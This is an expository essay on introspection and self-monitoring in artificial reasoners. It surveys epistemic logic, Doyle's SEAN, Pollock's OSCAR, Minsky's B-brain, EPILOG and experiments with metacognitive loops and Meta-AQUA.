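# Introspection and self-monitoring in a rational artificial reasoner

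## What does it mean for an artificial reasoner to examine itself?

In artificial intelligence and logic, introspection is a reasoning system's ability to form beliefs about its own beliefs and reasoning. A chess program reasons about the board when it evaluates a move, and about itself when it recognizes that it judges positions of this kind badly or that another minute of search would probably not change its choice. Logicians, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have studied this ability under names that include reflection, metareasoning and metacognition.

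According to McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, a machine introspects "when it comes to have beliefs about its own mental state". Bolander (2003) starts from this definition in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, a doctoral thesis on how to give machines this ability. The definition does not require consciousness. Similarly, in work on generative AI, *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) treats metacognition as a functional capacity to monitor and adjust one's own activity, and explicitly not as subjective awareness. McCarthy's definition does require that a machine can have beliefs, which needs some explanation.

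### Beliefs, and rules for using them

In logic-based artificial intelligence, the tradition to which Bolander's thesis belongs, a belief is a sentence in a formal language. The system stores these sentences in a knowledge base and derives new ones using rules of inference that only manipulate symbols. Bolander gives the example of a truck driver at a tunnel who knows that vehicles higher than 2 metres cannot pass and that the truck is 3 metres high. From these two sentences and a little arithmetic, the driver can formally prove that the truck cannot pass, and so looks for another route. A computer can carry out the same proof, and in this tradition reasoning consists of carrying out such proofs.

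People also attribute beliefs to systems that have no such store. One may say that a thermostat knows to turn on the heat when the room gets cold, but it contains no sentence to that effect. Bolander therefore distinguishes between an outsider using a logical theory to describe a system and the system itself using the theory to reason. Introspection in the sense that matters here belongs to the second use, because a thermostat has no stored beliefs to examine. Language models have no tidy list of stored sentences either, so the knowledge-base picture fits them only loosely, but it makes the distinctions that follow much easier to see.

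### The object level and the meta level

A system reasons about the world or its task at the object level, and about its own beliefs, inferences or computations at the meta level. The psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990) borrowed these terms from the mathematician David Hilbert to describe how people supervise their own memory. Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, gives the example of a student preparing for an exam. At the object level, the student reads the material, fills gaps in it by inference and tries to memorise it. At the meta level, the student monitors this work and adjusts it, for instance by going back to a chapter they have not yet learned.

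Monitoring carries information from the object level up to the meta level, and control carries decisions back down. For example, a reader is monitoring when she notices that she hasn't absorbed a chapter, and exercising control when she decides to read it again.

In *Metareasoning*, Cox and Raja (2008) describe the same picture for artificial agents and add a ground level below it, the world in which the agent acts. The object level perceives and acts on the ground level, and the meta level perceives and acts on the object level in much the same way. Metareasoning is deciding which computations to perform and when to stop. Their simplest case is a planner that always has some best plan so far and can improve it by working longer. The meta level decides whether the likely improvement is worth the delay, and if it isn't, the agent stops planning and carries out the plan it has.

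Researchers disagree about whether monitoring without control counts as self-examination. Ji and his co-authors count monitoring as metacognitive only if its result is available for later evaluation or control, which would exclude a confidence score that a system prints but nothing uses. McCarthy's definition is looser, since a belief about oneself satisfies it whether or not anything follows from that belief. The stricter test seems more useful for someone deciding how to build a reasoner, because a self-report that changes nothing cannot improve the reasoning.

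### The robot and the striped block

In Bolander's central example, a robot stores three sentences about some blocks: the black block is on the floor, the dotted block is on the black block, and the white block is on the floor. Somebody then adds a striped block, but the robot's store stays the same. A user tells the robot to put the striped block on the dotted one.

The robot should ask where the striped block is, but it will do so only if it recognizes that it does not know. It cannot infer this from its three sentences about blocks. It has to search its own store, find nothing about a striped block, and form the belief that this information is missing.

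Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, has a notation for this. For any sentence φ (phi), Bφ means that the agent believes φ, and ¬ means "not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) adds a subscript to B to show which agent is meant, but the subscript can be dropped when there is only one. Bolander writes most of the example with K, for knowledge, but the same forms work for belief. Let φ be "the striped block is on the white block".

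| Formula | Read aloud by the robot | Is it true of the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Bφ | "I believe that the striped block is on the white block." | No |
| B¬φ | "I believe that the striped block is not on the white block." | No |
| ¬Bφ | "I do not believe that the striped block is on the white block." | Yes, from the moment the block appears |
| B¬Bφ | "I believe that I do not believe that the striped block is on the white block." | Only after the robot has examined its own beliefs |

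The example depends on the difference between ¬Bφ and B¬Bφ. The formula ¬Bφ means that the robot does not believe φ, and a bystander could know this even if the robot didn't. The formula B¬Bφ means that the robot believes that it does not believe φ. The robot's rules of inference can use this introspective belief, which can lead the robot to ask.

Strictly, B¬Bφ is still too weak to express ignorance, because a robot that was sure the striped block was *not* on the white block would also fail to believe φ. To express that it has no view either way, the robot needs B(¬Bφ ∧ ¬B¬φ), where ∧ means "and", plus a matching formula for the floor and for every other block. Bolander writes this out as one long sentence covering all the possible positions. The shorter sentence "I know nothing about the striped block" contains a hidden contradiction.

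The B can also stack higher, as in BBBφ, and the notation sets no limit, though the robot needs only one step above the blocks. People do seem to have a limit. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*, Bolander cites studies in which children master knowledge about knowledge at around four and the next level at seven or eight, and he adds that adults seldom go beyond the third or fourth level.

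### What the store holds and what follows from it

So far "believes" has meant "has in its store", which is too narrow. Suppose a robot's store holds two sentences: the dotted block is on the black block, and if one thing is on another then the second is not on the first. If asked whether the black block is on the dotted one, the robot finds no stored answer, but a short proof from the two sentences shows that the answer is no. An explicit belief is a sentence in the store. An implicit belief is a sentence that follows from what is in the store, whether or not the system has derived it. When the robot completes the proof and stores the result, the implicit belief becomes explicit.

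A robot examining itself can search its store of sentences to find out whether a particular sentence is there. It is harder to determine whether a sentence *follows* from the store, because that depends on all possible proofs, and a robot that hasn't found a proof may have stopped searching too early.

Designers of expert systems met this problem in practice. In *Computational reflection*, Maes describes a rule from the medical program MYCIN: if it is not known whether any factors interfere with the patient's bleeding, conclude that there are none. Because this rule draws a medical conclusion from the program's own ignorance, it should fire only after the program has tried every ordinary rule that might settle the matter. EMYCIN, the software framework involved, could in principle apply its rules in any order, so it needed special code to hold this kind of rule back. MYCIN filled a gap in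 its beliefs with an assumption, where the blocks robot would ask a question, so MYCIN depended far more on being right about what it did not know.

Logicians describe an agent with full access to its own beliefs by means of two principles. Positive introspection holds that if the system believes φ, it believes that it believes φ:

Bφ → BBφ

Negative introspection holds that if the system does not believe φ, it believes that it does not believe φ:

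¬Bφ → B¬Bφ

The arrow means "if … then". If a robot satisfies the first principle, positive introspection, and believes that the dotted block is on the black one, it also believes that it believes this. With negative introspection, the robot would automatically have had the belief B¬Bφ about the striped block, that is, the belief that it does not believe φ. Bolander states both principles for knowledge and considers them natural for belief too, though philosophers still argue over whether even positive introspection holds for knowledge.

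Suppose a reasoner satisfies both positive and negative introspection and is consistent, meaning that it never believes a sentence together with its negation. Such a reasoner is never wrong about what it believes. If it believed that it believed φ, but did not believe φ, then by negative introspection it would also believe that it did not believe φ. It would then believe both Bφ and ¬Bφ, which contradicts the assumption that it is consistent. If instead it believed φ while believing that it did not, positive introspection would give it the belief that it did, which leads to the same contradiction. Few real systems are likely to come near this accuracy, particularly if "believes" covers implicit belief, so it is safer to treat the two principles as idealisations than as a specification for a machine.

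### What "rational" asks of a reasoner

A rational reasoner's beliefs should cohere, which requires at least that they not contradict one another. In classical logic, any sentence follows from a contradiction, so Bolander regards an agent with inconsistent beliefs as potentially useless. It could derive both that the truck fits through the tunnel and that it does not.

Coherent beliefs can still be baseless, so the inferences also have to fit the evidence. Bolander imagines the dotted block standing in the robot's line of sight and hiding part of the floor. The robot's evidence then fits both a world with a white block behind the dotted one and a world without it, so a rational robot believes neither that the space is occupied nor that it is empty.

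Self-examination also concerns the resources that thinking uses. Cox and Raja trace much of the interest in metareasoning to the fact that finite agents can often reach only approximate solutions to large problems in uncertain surroundings. Maes lists the limits as finite memory, finite processing power, a deadline, and knowledge of the world that is incomplete and partly wrong. A system that ignores these limits in effect assumes that it has unlimited resources, and it fails when that assumption is false.

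This last demand conflicts with the others. A reasoner that pursued coherence by comparing each new belief with every consequence of its stored beliefs would never get anything done. "Rational" here therefore can't require logical perfection. A reasoner can be rational and still have an inconsistency in its beliefs that it had no good reason to look for.

### Looking inward, and being watched

McCarthy's definition specifies what an introspective belief is about, but not how the system formed it. Suppose the blocks robot reviews a log of its own arm movements, sees that it has never handled a striped block, and concludes that it probably has no information about one. This is a belief about its own mental state, but the robot inferred it from its behaviour, and a bystander with the same log could have reached the same conclusion. Introspection in the stricter sense uses access that the bystander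 lacks.

Maes gives a useful account of such access. A system that steers a robot arm may contain a record of the arm's position, linked to the arm so that pushing the arm changes the record and changing the record moves the arm. Maes calls this link causal connection, and defines a reflective system as one that has a causally connected representation of itself. If the system's beliefs change, its self-description changes with them. Maes concludes that such a system always represents the relevant aspects of itself accurately. This is true by definition, so the hard part is still to determine, case by case, whether a given machine has the connection. Even a machine that has it represents itself incompletely, since no representation contains everything about the thing it represents.

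In *Computational Metacognition*, Cox, Mohammad and colleagues (2021) describe an agent they built. Its meta level reads a trace of the agent's mental states and the operations that led from one to the next. The trace should contain a goal before planning and a plan afterwards. If planning has run and there is no plan, the agent's reasoning went wrong, and the meta level can detect this before the agent acts in the world. Self-monitoring is watching one's own reasoning as it runs in order to catch errors, stalls or surprises.

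An engineer could also read the trace and spot the missing plan, but that would be oversight by someone else. In self-monitoring, the system whose reasoning produced the trace also holds the belief that the plan is missing and can act on it. An outside overseer may be slower and see less, but need not share the reasoner's faults, whereas a self-monitor may depend on the same rules that went wrong.

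Self-monitoring is harder to distinguish from outside oversight when a system consists of several programs. Ji and his co-authors allow a separate verifier or memory component to do the monitoring. A verifier that checks a language model's answers is an outside overseer if "the system" means only the model, but part of a self-monitoring system if it means all the components together. A claim that a system monitors itself is therefore hard to assess without knowing which components count as part of the system.

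Three questions about artificial self-examination remain. The first is whether to build it in at all. The blocks robot might have managed with a fixed rule to ask for help whenever a command contains an unfamiliar word, and self-examination takes time that it could spend on the blocks. The second is how far to trust the results. The robot's belief that it does not believe φ, written B¬Bφ, can be false like any other belief, and a robot that is wrong about its own ignorance will ask its user unnecessary questions or act when it should have asked. The third is what problems self-reference can cause. Once a store contains sentences about the store, some of them can be about themselves, and a reasoner that follows its ordinary rules can derive a contradiction from such a sentence.

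## Why might a reasoning system need reasoners that examine it?

A fixed rule of asking for help with unfamiliar words would make the blocks robot ask when the striped block first appears. But if the user has already told the robot that the striped block is heavy, the word "striped" is familiar and the robot won't ask, even though its store contains nothing about where the block is. A robot that searched its store for the block's position would ask in both cases.

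Designers can't anticipate every gap in a system's knowledge, since many appear only after the reasoning has begun. In *OSCAR*, his account of a reasoning program of the same name, the philosopher Pollock describes an agent that is planning to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich and discovers that it doesn't know where the peanut butter is. The program's planning part passes such questions to the part that forms beliefs. If reasoning alone can't answer one, finding the answer becomes a goal, and the system looks for a plan to get the information, such as checking a cupboard.

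This handles ignorance without any introspective belief, because an unanswered question on a list is enough to start the search. The belief B¬Bφ becomes useful when the system has to draw a conclusion from its ignorance. In his MIT thesis, *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection*, Doyle (1980) considers a program that has to say whether it took a certain action and finds no record of it. If the program believes that it could only have taken the action deliberately, and that it records its deliberate actions, it can conclude that it didn't take the action. If it knows that one of its built-in routines moves blocks out of the way without recording it, the program should answer that it may have taken the action. Both answers depend on the program's beliefs about how its records are made.

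Another argument for self-examination is that a reasoner's rules may be faulty. Pollock's *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition* uses the rule that if something looks red, one may believe that it is red. The rule fails under coloured lights. To discover this, an agent has to compare the conclusions it drew by the rule with what turned out to be true, and notice that the errors occur when the lights are coloured. It can then suspend the rule under red lamps and keep it in daylight. A learning program that receives the lighting as an input could learn the same exception by trial and error, with no beliefs about its own inferences, but it would have no obvious way to find and withdraw the earlier conclusions that depended on the rule.

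A reasoner may also have several sound methods and need to choose between them. According to *Examining the Society of Mind*, the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert found that no single method was adequate even for getting a robot to build towers of blocks. Doyle gives an example of choosing badly, in which a man planning a shelter first considers which clays he knows of and how to carry them. He then asks where to build and finds that the best site is a flood plain, where clay is useless and a thatched hut would do. Each of his inferences may have been correct, but he wasted effort by making them in the wrong order.

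Finally, planning often depends on predicting one's own later reasoning. In Pollock's example, someone accepts an invitation to speak at a conference with only a rough plan to fly to Los Angeles and rent a car. Accepting is reasonable only if they can expect to work out the details later. The same is true of promising to meet a friend's flight before the friend has bought a ticket, but here the friend also relies on the prediction. Such predictions don't require introspection in the stricter sense, since a colleague who had watched the speaker arrange ten earlier trips could make them too.

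*Computational Introspection* (Batali, 1983) surveys designs by Brian Smith, Richard Weyhrauch and Doyle, each of which can manipulate representations of its own program and current situation. Batali argues more generally that an agent without introspection cannot represent certain problems that it must be able to solve. "Which of my rules misled me?" seems to be one such problem, since a system whose language covers only blocks cannot state it. But the system needs introspection for this only if it has to solve the problem itself. A programmer reading the logs could solve it instead, which may be good enough for a system that runs under close supervision.

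### Doyle's program: inference as an action

Doyle had already taken up what he called the problem of control in *Reflexive Interpreters*, a proposal from two years before his thesis. People usually give a program facts without saying which conclusions to draw from them, and a program that tries to draw them all will never finish. His answer in the thesis was to treat drawing a conclusion as an action, like opening a door, so that the program can reason about whether to do it.

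The program, which Doyle named SEAN, stores its concepts, beliefs, desires, intentions and procedures in a single logical language. The language includes a name for the program itself, so the program can store sentences about its own beliefs alongside sentences about things like doors. It repeatedly reflects on its current state of mind and acts on what it finds there, either by moving or by making an inference.

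Whenever the program infers Q from P, it records that step, and Doyle calls this record, rather than P, the reason for Q. The program believes Q only while at least one reason for Q is valid, and a reason is valid only while the program still believes whatever the step started from. The program can also conclude that a step was a mistake, perhaps because the circumstances were unusual. It then adds another reason that defeats the first, and this new reason can also be defeated.

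Doyle illustrates this with a robot called Robbie, who is opening a door when a woman approaches. Robbie considers whether to hold the door for her or ignore her. His first reason to hold it is that chivalry requires it. He then thinks that a modern woman finds chivalry insulting, which is a reason not to act on the first reason. This leaves him with no reason for either option, so he keeps thinking and finds that politeness towards peers also favours holding the door. Nothing defeats this reason and nothing favours ignoring her, so he holds the door. If Robbie had travelled back to the early twentieth century, the change of period would have defeated his objection to chivalry, and the original reason would have been valid again.

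The reasons in such a decision come from what Doyle calls policies, intentions that express the program's values. A policy can propose an option, give a reason for or against it, or give a reason against another reason. A policy can also make one sort of reason override another in certain circumstances. Doyle deliberately uses this approach instead of numerical weights, so the program can settle conflicts case by case and explain afterwards how. It can therefore also face a real dilemma when it has two kinds of value and no way to compare them.

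The stored reasons also let the program repair itself. When two of its beliefs conflict, it traces their reasons back to the beliefs they rest on, lists the changes that would restore consistency, and deliberates about which to make. A faulty skill is harder to repair because skills normally run as fast routines that don't show the reasoning behind them. The program therefore works back from the routine to the plan it came from, steps through the routine symbolically to find where the fault arises, and classifies the fault as one of several known types. It then chooses a correction, changes the plan, and turns the plan back into a fast routine. Doyle expected the program to take most of its steps through these unreflective routines, with deliberation controlling them.

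Doyle never had a complete working version. He and others had built and tested many of the parts, some only on small problems. He guessed that the stored records would take about 100 times the space of a conventional program, and some of his test programs spent a quarter of an hour of processor time on trivial problems. He defended this overhead by arguing that a program that discards the information in these records has to search blindly, which takes an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. He expected the computation needed with the records to grow roughly in line with the problem's size, so that even a hundredfold overhead would eventually be worthwhile. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on deliberation removing the search, which he could not demonstrate on the computers he had.

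### Pollock's OSCAR: overriding the default

Doyle's program could in principle deliberate about any inference, whereas Pollock starts from a procedure that runs without deliberation and adds the ability to interfere with it. His system, OSCAR, keeps a queue of new perceptions, new conclusions and unanswered questions. It takes the highest-priority item, processes it, adds the results to the queue, and repeats indefinitely. A fixed rule sets the priorities. Pollock found that dealing with simpler formulas first helps in theorem proving.

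He argues that any such agent needs a default procedure. An agent needs some beliefs about the world to decide how to investigate a question. If it had to decide this before forming any belief, it could never form its first one. Some reasoning must therefore happen without the agent first deciding to do it.

Pollock calls thinking about one's own thinking reflexive cognition, and proposes two ways for it to intervene in OSCAR. One is to let the agent reorder its queue, as a student might look through an exam and answer the easy problems first. Pollock thinks this explains much of the advantage an experienced mathematician has over an equally bright first-year student. The mathematician has learned which lines of reasoning to try first, whereas the student has to take them in the default order.

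The agent could also refuse to accept a conclusion. OSCAR normally accepts an argument's conclusion if it has found nothing that defeats the argument. But mathematicians sometimes "prove" a result that looks wrong, can't find the error, and set the result aside while keeping their premises. Pollock would let the agent do the same by giving it limited power over the module that decides which arguments stand. Another of his examples is the gambler's fallacy. He writes that most people who consciously avoid it couldn't explain exactly what is wrong with it, and avoid it because they have learned that such reasoning gets them into trouble.

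In the chapter, reasoning also supervises what Pollock calls "quick and inflexible" modules. One of these lets a person predict where a baseball will land without calculating, on the assumption that nothing will get in its way. If the ball is about to hit a telephone pole, slower reasoning has to correct the prediction. A person can introspect on the belief such a module produces but not on how the module works, so reasoning can override a bad output without being able to find the fault that caused it.

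Pollock wants the override to be limited. An agent that could believe whatever it wanted could believe that it had achieved its goals and never act. Letting an agent choose what to think about is safer, but it lets a scholar avoid thinking about an objection to a cherished theory. In a summary on the OSCAR Project website, Pollock argues that people can be irrational in their beliefs only because they can redirect their own thinking. If that is right, reflexive cognition introduces a kind of error that a purely automatic reasoner could not make. He leaves open how much power an agent should have over its own thinking. He says that OSCAR could accommodate both overrides, so for now the case for them rests on the human examples.

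### Minsky's B-brain

Minsky's proposal requires much less of the part that examines. In *B-Brains*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, he divides a mind into an A-brain, which deals with the outside world, and a B-brain, which deals with the A-brain. The B-brain tries to predict and control what the A-brain does, just as the A-brain tries to predict and control events outside. The B-brain can also experiment on the A-brain and supervise how it learns.

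Minsky lists some things that B might learn to recognize and how it could respond to each. If A seems to be repeating itself, B makes it stop and do something else. If A seems confused, B inhibits that activity. If A does something that B considers good, B makes A remember it. If A is caught up in too much detail, B moves it to a higher-level view, and if A is too vague, B directs it to the details.

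A B-brain, which watches an A-brain, could detect repetition by comparing the A-brain's recent states, without knowing whether the A-brain is thinking about blocks or baseball. A B-brain that did only this could be far simpler than the A-brain, and the same one could serve many different A-brains. Judging whether an A-brain is going into too much detail is harder, because the right amount depends on the task. A surgeon and a hospital manager should think about the same operation at different levels of detail, and a B-brain that knew nothing about hospitals would have no basis for telling either of them to change. To give more useful advice, a B-brain seems to need more knowledge of the A-brain's subject.

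Minsky later replaced the pair with a stack of several levels. *Levels of Mental Activities* describes a woman, Joan, who hears a sound, turns her head and sees a car coming. Turning towards the sound is an inborn reaction, and she has learned how to respond to an oncoming car. She deliberates when she considers what to say at a meeting, and she reacts to recent events in her own brain only at the reflective level. On this view, self-examination is one more level above others that can often work without it.

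### Following good rules without believing anything about them

The case against building in self-examination starts from the fact that a reasoner can follow a rule without having any beliefs about it. Abram Demski, who works in agent foundations (the study of idealised reasoners and decision-makers), distinguishes simple Bayesians from reflective ones. A Bayesian expresses its beliefs as probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. A simple Bayesian only does this, while a reflective Bayesian also believes that it reasons this way, or that it ought to.

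For example, suppose that a forecasting program gives rain a probability of 0.3, and that air pressure falls before 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones. When the pressure falls, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of rain:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

This calculation does not refer to the program. If the program also believed "I am a Bayesian", its forecast would still be 0.63, and it would have one more belief that could be false. That belief could help only with another task, such as deciding whether to trust the 80% figure.

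Pollock, despite his interest in reflexive cognition, argues that a reasoner can follow rules of reasoning without examining itself. He compares these rules to the rules for riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right doesn't need to consult a rule to turn the handlebars to the right. Similarly, a reasoner that believes P and "if P then Q" can infer Q simply because it has those two beliefs. If it first had to believe that it had them, it would also need a belief about that belief, and so on without end. Good reasoning therefore can't always require self-examination. A designer who wants to include self-examination needs a more specific justification, such as that some rules fail in some circumstances or that some methods compete.

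Fixed procedures can also perform very well. Geoff Sutcliffe, a founder of a standard library of theorem-proving problems, chose 212 of them for a comparison between OSCAR and Otter, a leading theorem prover. Pollock reports that OSCAR was on average 40 times faster and solved 16 problems that Otter did not, while Otter solved only 3 that OSCAR did not. He credits OSCAR's method of reasoning forwards from the premises and backwards from the question at the same time, which doesn't require OSCAR to have beliefs about itself. Pollock was reporting on his own program, and theorem-proving problems are unusually well defined. Still, the result suggests that some problems that seem to require self-management can be solved by choosing a good default procedure.

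A fixed error handler may be enough even when reasoning goes wrong. *Metareasoning as an Integral Part of Commonsense and Autocognitive Reasoning* (Morbini and Schubert, 2008) describes EPILOG, a question-answering system that works backwards from a question through a series of subgoals. A built-in check detects when the same subgoal turns up twice along one line of reasoning, which means the line has gone in a circle. This check does the first job on Minsky's list without a B-brain. If the subgoal turns up on two different lines, EPILOG links them to avoid doing the same work twice.

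The check is weak because it needs an exact definition of "the same subgoal". EPILOG counts two subgoals as the same if they have the same formula and the later one uses the same knowledge base, or one that inherits from it. The check would therefore miss a line of reasoning whose formulas grow slightly longer at each step, because no subgoal repeats. A limit on the number of steps would stop this reasoning. EPILOG applies such a limit when determining whether it knows something, but a limit can also cut off a search that was one step from success.

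Fixed handlers seem best suited to faults that a designer can describe in advance and that call for the same response every time. So the robot doesn't need much introspection to handle the striped block. It only needs a rule to ask whenever it searches for a block's position and finds nothing, whether or not the word "striped" is new. Doyle's hut builder is a better case for self-examination. He doesn't repeat himself, run past a time limit, or make an invalid inference. To see what is going wrong, he would have to notice that the choice of clay depends on a decision he has not yet made.

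### One reasoner or a separate overseer

Designers who build in self-examination have to decide where to put it. Minsky gives the job to a separate part of the mind. Morbini and Schubert argue that self-examination needn't be on an entirely different level. To determine whether it knows something, EPILOG starts a second question-answering process inside the first, using the same machinery, and checks whether that process finds an answer.

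Morbini and Schubert asked EPILOG, "What do you know about the appearance of pigs?" EPILOG's store contained the sentence that pigs are thick-bodied and another classifying "thick-bodied" as a word about appearance. Under a general rule, a sentence applying such a word to something states a fact about its appearance. EPILOG inferred that it had a fact about the appearance of pigs, and gave that fact as its answer. It used ordinary inference over sentences, some of which were about other sentences. Morbini and Schubert conclude that in their design the object level and the meta level differ in the syntax of the knowledge, and are not two separate parts of the system.

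A reasoner that examines its own reasoning can use everything it knows to do so. Pollock remarks that it would be foolish to keep working on problems for one's scientific theory while being stalked by a tiger. A reasoner that knows about both the theory and the tiger can see this. A separate overseer that only watched the pattern of reasoning would have no reason to interrupt what looked like steady progress. To give good advice, it would need access to facts about tigers, and eventually to most of what the reasoner knows.

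The disadvantage of an integrated reasoner is that it examines itself with the same machinery that may be at fault. If it gets stuck in a hopeless search, it may never run the check that would detect this, because that check is just another task in its queue. A separate monitor running alongside it would still be working. Morbini and Schubert concentrated on questions about the system's own knowledge, and say they have no fully worked-out account of how such a system would control its reasoning. They tentatively suggest including reasoning steps in the agent's overall plan along with physical actions, so that planning would also determine what the agent thinks about.

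Integration also allows a bad rule to affect the checks that should catch it. Suppose a reasoner treats "I have found no objection" as meaning "there is no objection". If it checks whether a conclusion is safe, it will look for an objection, fail to find one, and use the same rule to declare the conclusion safe. *A Proposal for Research With the Goal of Formulating A Computational Theory* (Batali, 1985) describes an agent that would be especially exposed to this problem. The agent would use an explicit theory of rationality to choose its actions, including those involved in working out how to apply the theory. If the theory were wrong, the agent would rely on it even while trying to find the mistake.

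A separate monitor can catch a bad rule in a reasoner only if it reasons differently. A copy of the reasoner would have the same bad rule and would probably approve the same conclusions. The monitor's agreement is good evidence for a conclusion only to the extent that the monitor could have disagreed.

A reasoner and the one that examines it can also share a fault because they depend on the same information. Doyle's block-moving routine shifts an obstructing block without recording the move. A separate B-brain that relied on the program's records would miss the move too, however well it reasoned, and would have to look at the table to detect it. If a robot and its monitor both locate the blocks using the same misaligned camera, the monitor will confirm the robot's mistakes.

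One response is to use several monitors that track different things. The robot architecture in *Crossing Boundaries* combines introspection at three levels, covering both the components for planning, action and vision and the underlying software that connects them. The aim is to make the system more robust than any one mechanism could alone. If the vision component crashed, for instance, a monitor with access only to the planner's beliefs might detect only that no new objects were appearing, which also happens in an empty room. A monitor of the underlying software could detect that the component had stopped.

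## Does checking its own reasoning make a system more accurate?

Doyle, Pollock and Minsky argued for self-examination mainly from examples. Other researchers have built systems that check themselves and compared them with systems that don't. Checking often helped, but some self-checking systems did worse than those without checks because they overreacted to small problems or made harmful repairs.

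### Note, assess, guide

Several of these systems use what Anderson and Perlis, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, call the metacognitive loop. A system with this loop has expectations about how its actions will turn out and how well it should perform. When an expectation fails, the system notes the failure, assesses the problem, and guides a response. One of their examples is a driverless vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge race that kept trying to drive through a fence it could not see. If the vehicle had expected to move forward, it could have noticed that it wasn't moving, even without knowing about the fence, and then backed away or called for help.

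Anderson and Perlis base the loop on active logic, a form of inference in which each step takes time and the current time is itself one of the system's beliefs. Suppose a reasoner is waiting in a restaurant for a friend it expects at noon. At noon, a rule turns the expectation into the belief that the friend is there, which contradicts what the reasoner sees. Another rule detects that its beliefs include both a sentence and its negation, and records the contradiction. The reasoner then looks up this kind of problem in a list, finds "missed appointment", and tries the first remedy, phoning the friend. If nothing on the list matches, it can ask for help, use trial and error, or give up.

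The loop detects contradictions only between explicit beliefs, so it misses a conflict among implicit beliefs until the system derives both sides. Anderson and Perlis accept this limit because they want the loop to be fast and its inferences shallow.

One program with a self-monitoring loop moves trains at a user's request. A user asks it to send "the Boston train" to New York, sees it move a train, says no, and repeats the request. The program treats the repeated request as a sign that it chose the wrong train, so it picks another train in Boston or asks the user to name one. An earlier program, TRAINS-96, would have sent the same train again. This is a useful kind of recovery, but a single exchange doesn't establish how often the program recovers correctly.

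### A learner whose rewards change

Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006), in *The metacognitive loop I*, measured the loop's effect on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Their learner moved around a grid of 64 squares with rewards in two opposite corners. After 10,000 actions, enough to learn a good policy (a choice of action for each square), the experimenters abruptly changed the rewards and let it continue for another 10,000. They tested 22 different changes, 20 times each.

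The ordinary learner used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each square and updates those estimates with experience. It took a random action 5% of the time so that it could eventually discover that the rewards had changed. Its score was its average reward per action divided by the best achievable average, so a perfect learner would score 1. The larger the change, the worse the ordinary learner scored afterwards, with a correlation of −0.85.

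The other versions waited for three failed expectations before responding.

| Version | Response | Average score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | Keeps learning as before | 0.530 |
| Simple loop | Discards its policy and starts again | 0.545 |
| Sensitive loop | Does the same, but also monitors average reward and the time between rewards | 0.546 |
| Steady exploration | Acts randomly 80% of the time for 2,000 turns | 0.510 |
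| Decaying exploration | Starts at 80% random actions and falls to 5% over 2,000 turns | 0.526 |
| Sophisticated loop | Judges how serious the change is, then either starts again or explores more for a while | 0.567 |

The best version improved the average score by 0.037, or about 7%. The gains came mostly from large changes. When the experimenters only swapped rewards of 19 and 21, the old policy was still good, but the simple loop discarded it and so did worse than the ordinary learner. The sensitive loop detected large changes sooner but also reacted to minor problems, and sometimes went through three or four policies in one run.

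The sophisticated loop avoided much of this by scoring each failed expectation by its seriousness. For example, a valuable reward turning into a penalty scored four, and an unusually long wait for a reward scored two. If the scores of three failures added up to more than seven, the learner started again. Otherwise it only explored more. The loop then waited 2,000 turns before responding again, to give the remedy time to work. On average it did at least as well as the ordinary learner at every size of change, but after some large changes it misjudged their size and did worse than the sensitive loop.

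These results don't show that the same loop would work as well elsewhere. Anderson and colleagues designed the sophisticated version after seeing how the simpler ones failed, and then tested it on the same 22 changes. The ranking also depends on how long the test lasts. Steady exploration had the lowest average overall, but over the last 2,000 turns it scored 0.70 and the ordinary learner 0.60. Exploring had lowered its early scores, and it was only beginning to benefit when the test ended.

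A performance monitor can also miss a change that creates an opportunity. If a penalty in one corner becomes a reward, a learner that avoids that corner will rarely detect the change, because its usual rewards may continue as expected.

Anderson and colleagues give a condition for when the loop improves performance. Let D be the number of real changes it detects, V the average value of responding to one, F the number of false alarms, and I the average cost of an unnecessary response. Leaving aside the computation that the loop uses, it helps when

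D × V > F × I

The rewards in the experiment were fixed amounts, so an unexpected reward was good evidence of a real change. If rewards varied randomly, the same rule would produce more false alarms, and the learner would need a model of the normal variation to distinguish it from a real change.

More recent work applies self-monitoring to learning itself. The learner in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) monitors its own stability and restricts its learning when that learning seems unreliable. It also has a mechanism for restoring trust in its learning, whereas the earlier loop more crudely waited a fixed number of turns.

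### Programs that diagnose their own failures

The grid learner could respond to a failure without identifying which of its beliefs was wrong. Cox and Ram (1999), in *Introspective multistrategy learning*, tested Meta-AQUA, a program that tries to find the cause of its failures. It reads simple stories and explains surprising events. Suppose one of its beliefs is that people hit things only to hurt them. When it reads that Lynn hit a ball, it predicts that she wanted to hurt the ball, but the program then reads that she hit it hard so that it would reach Elvis.

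Meta-AQUA keeps a trace of the reasoning that led to its prediction. From this trace it determines that it had no other explanation for hitting, and sets itself the goal of acquiring one and storing it where it can find it again. It then plans which learning algorithms to run and in what order. The order can matter a great deal, because an algorithm that deletes weak memories, if run first, may remove one that another algorithm would have strengthened.

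Cox and Ram ran the program on 166 stories in six sequences. It received a point for asking a question about a surprising or interesting event, another for giving any answer, and a third if the researcher judged the answer correct. When it used learning goals and planned the order of its repairs, it averaged 93.67 points per sequence. It averaged 76.00 when it diagnosed its failures but ran the repairs in random order, and 46.67 with no learning.

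The benefit was larger when only correct answers counted. In one sequence of 24 stories, the full version gave 25 correct answers, the random-order version 7, and the version without learning 1. The random-order version also tried to learn 26 times, compared with 8 for the full version. On one of these stories, the random-order version scored fewer points than the version without learning, apparently because its repairs had interfered with one another.

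Both learning versions used the trace to diagnose failures, so the gap between them shows the value of setting goals and planning repairs, not diagnosis. A program that always ran its repairs in a sensible order chosen by a designer would have been a stronger baseline than one that ran them at random. Cox and Ram left testing a version without the diagnostic step to later research.

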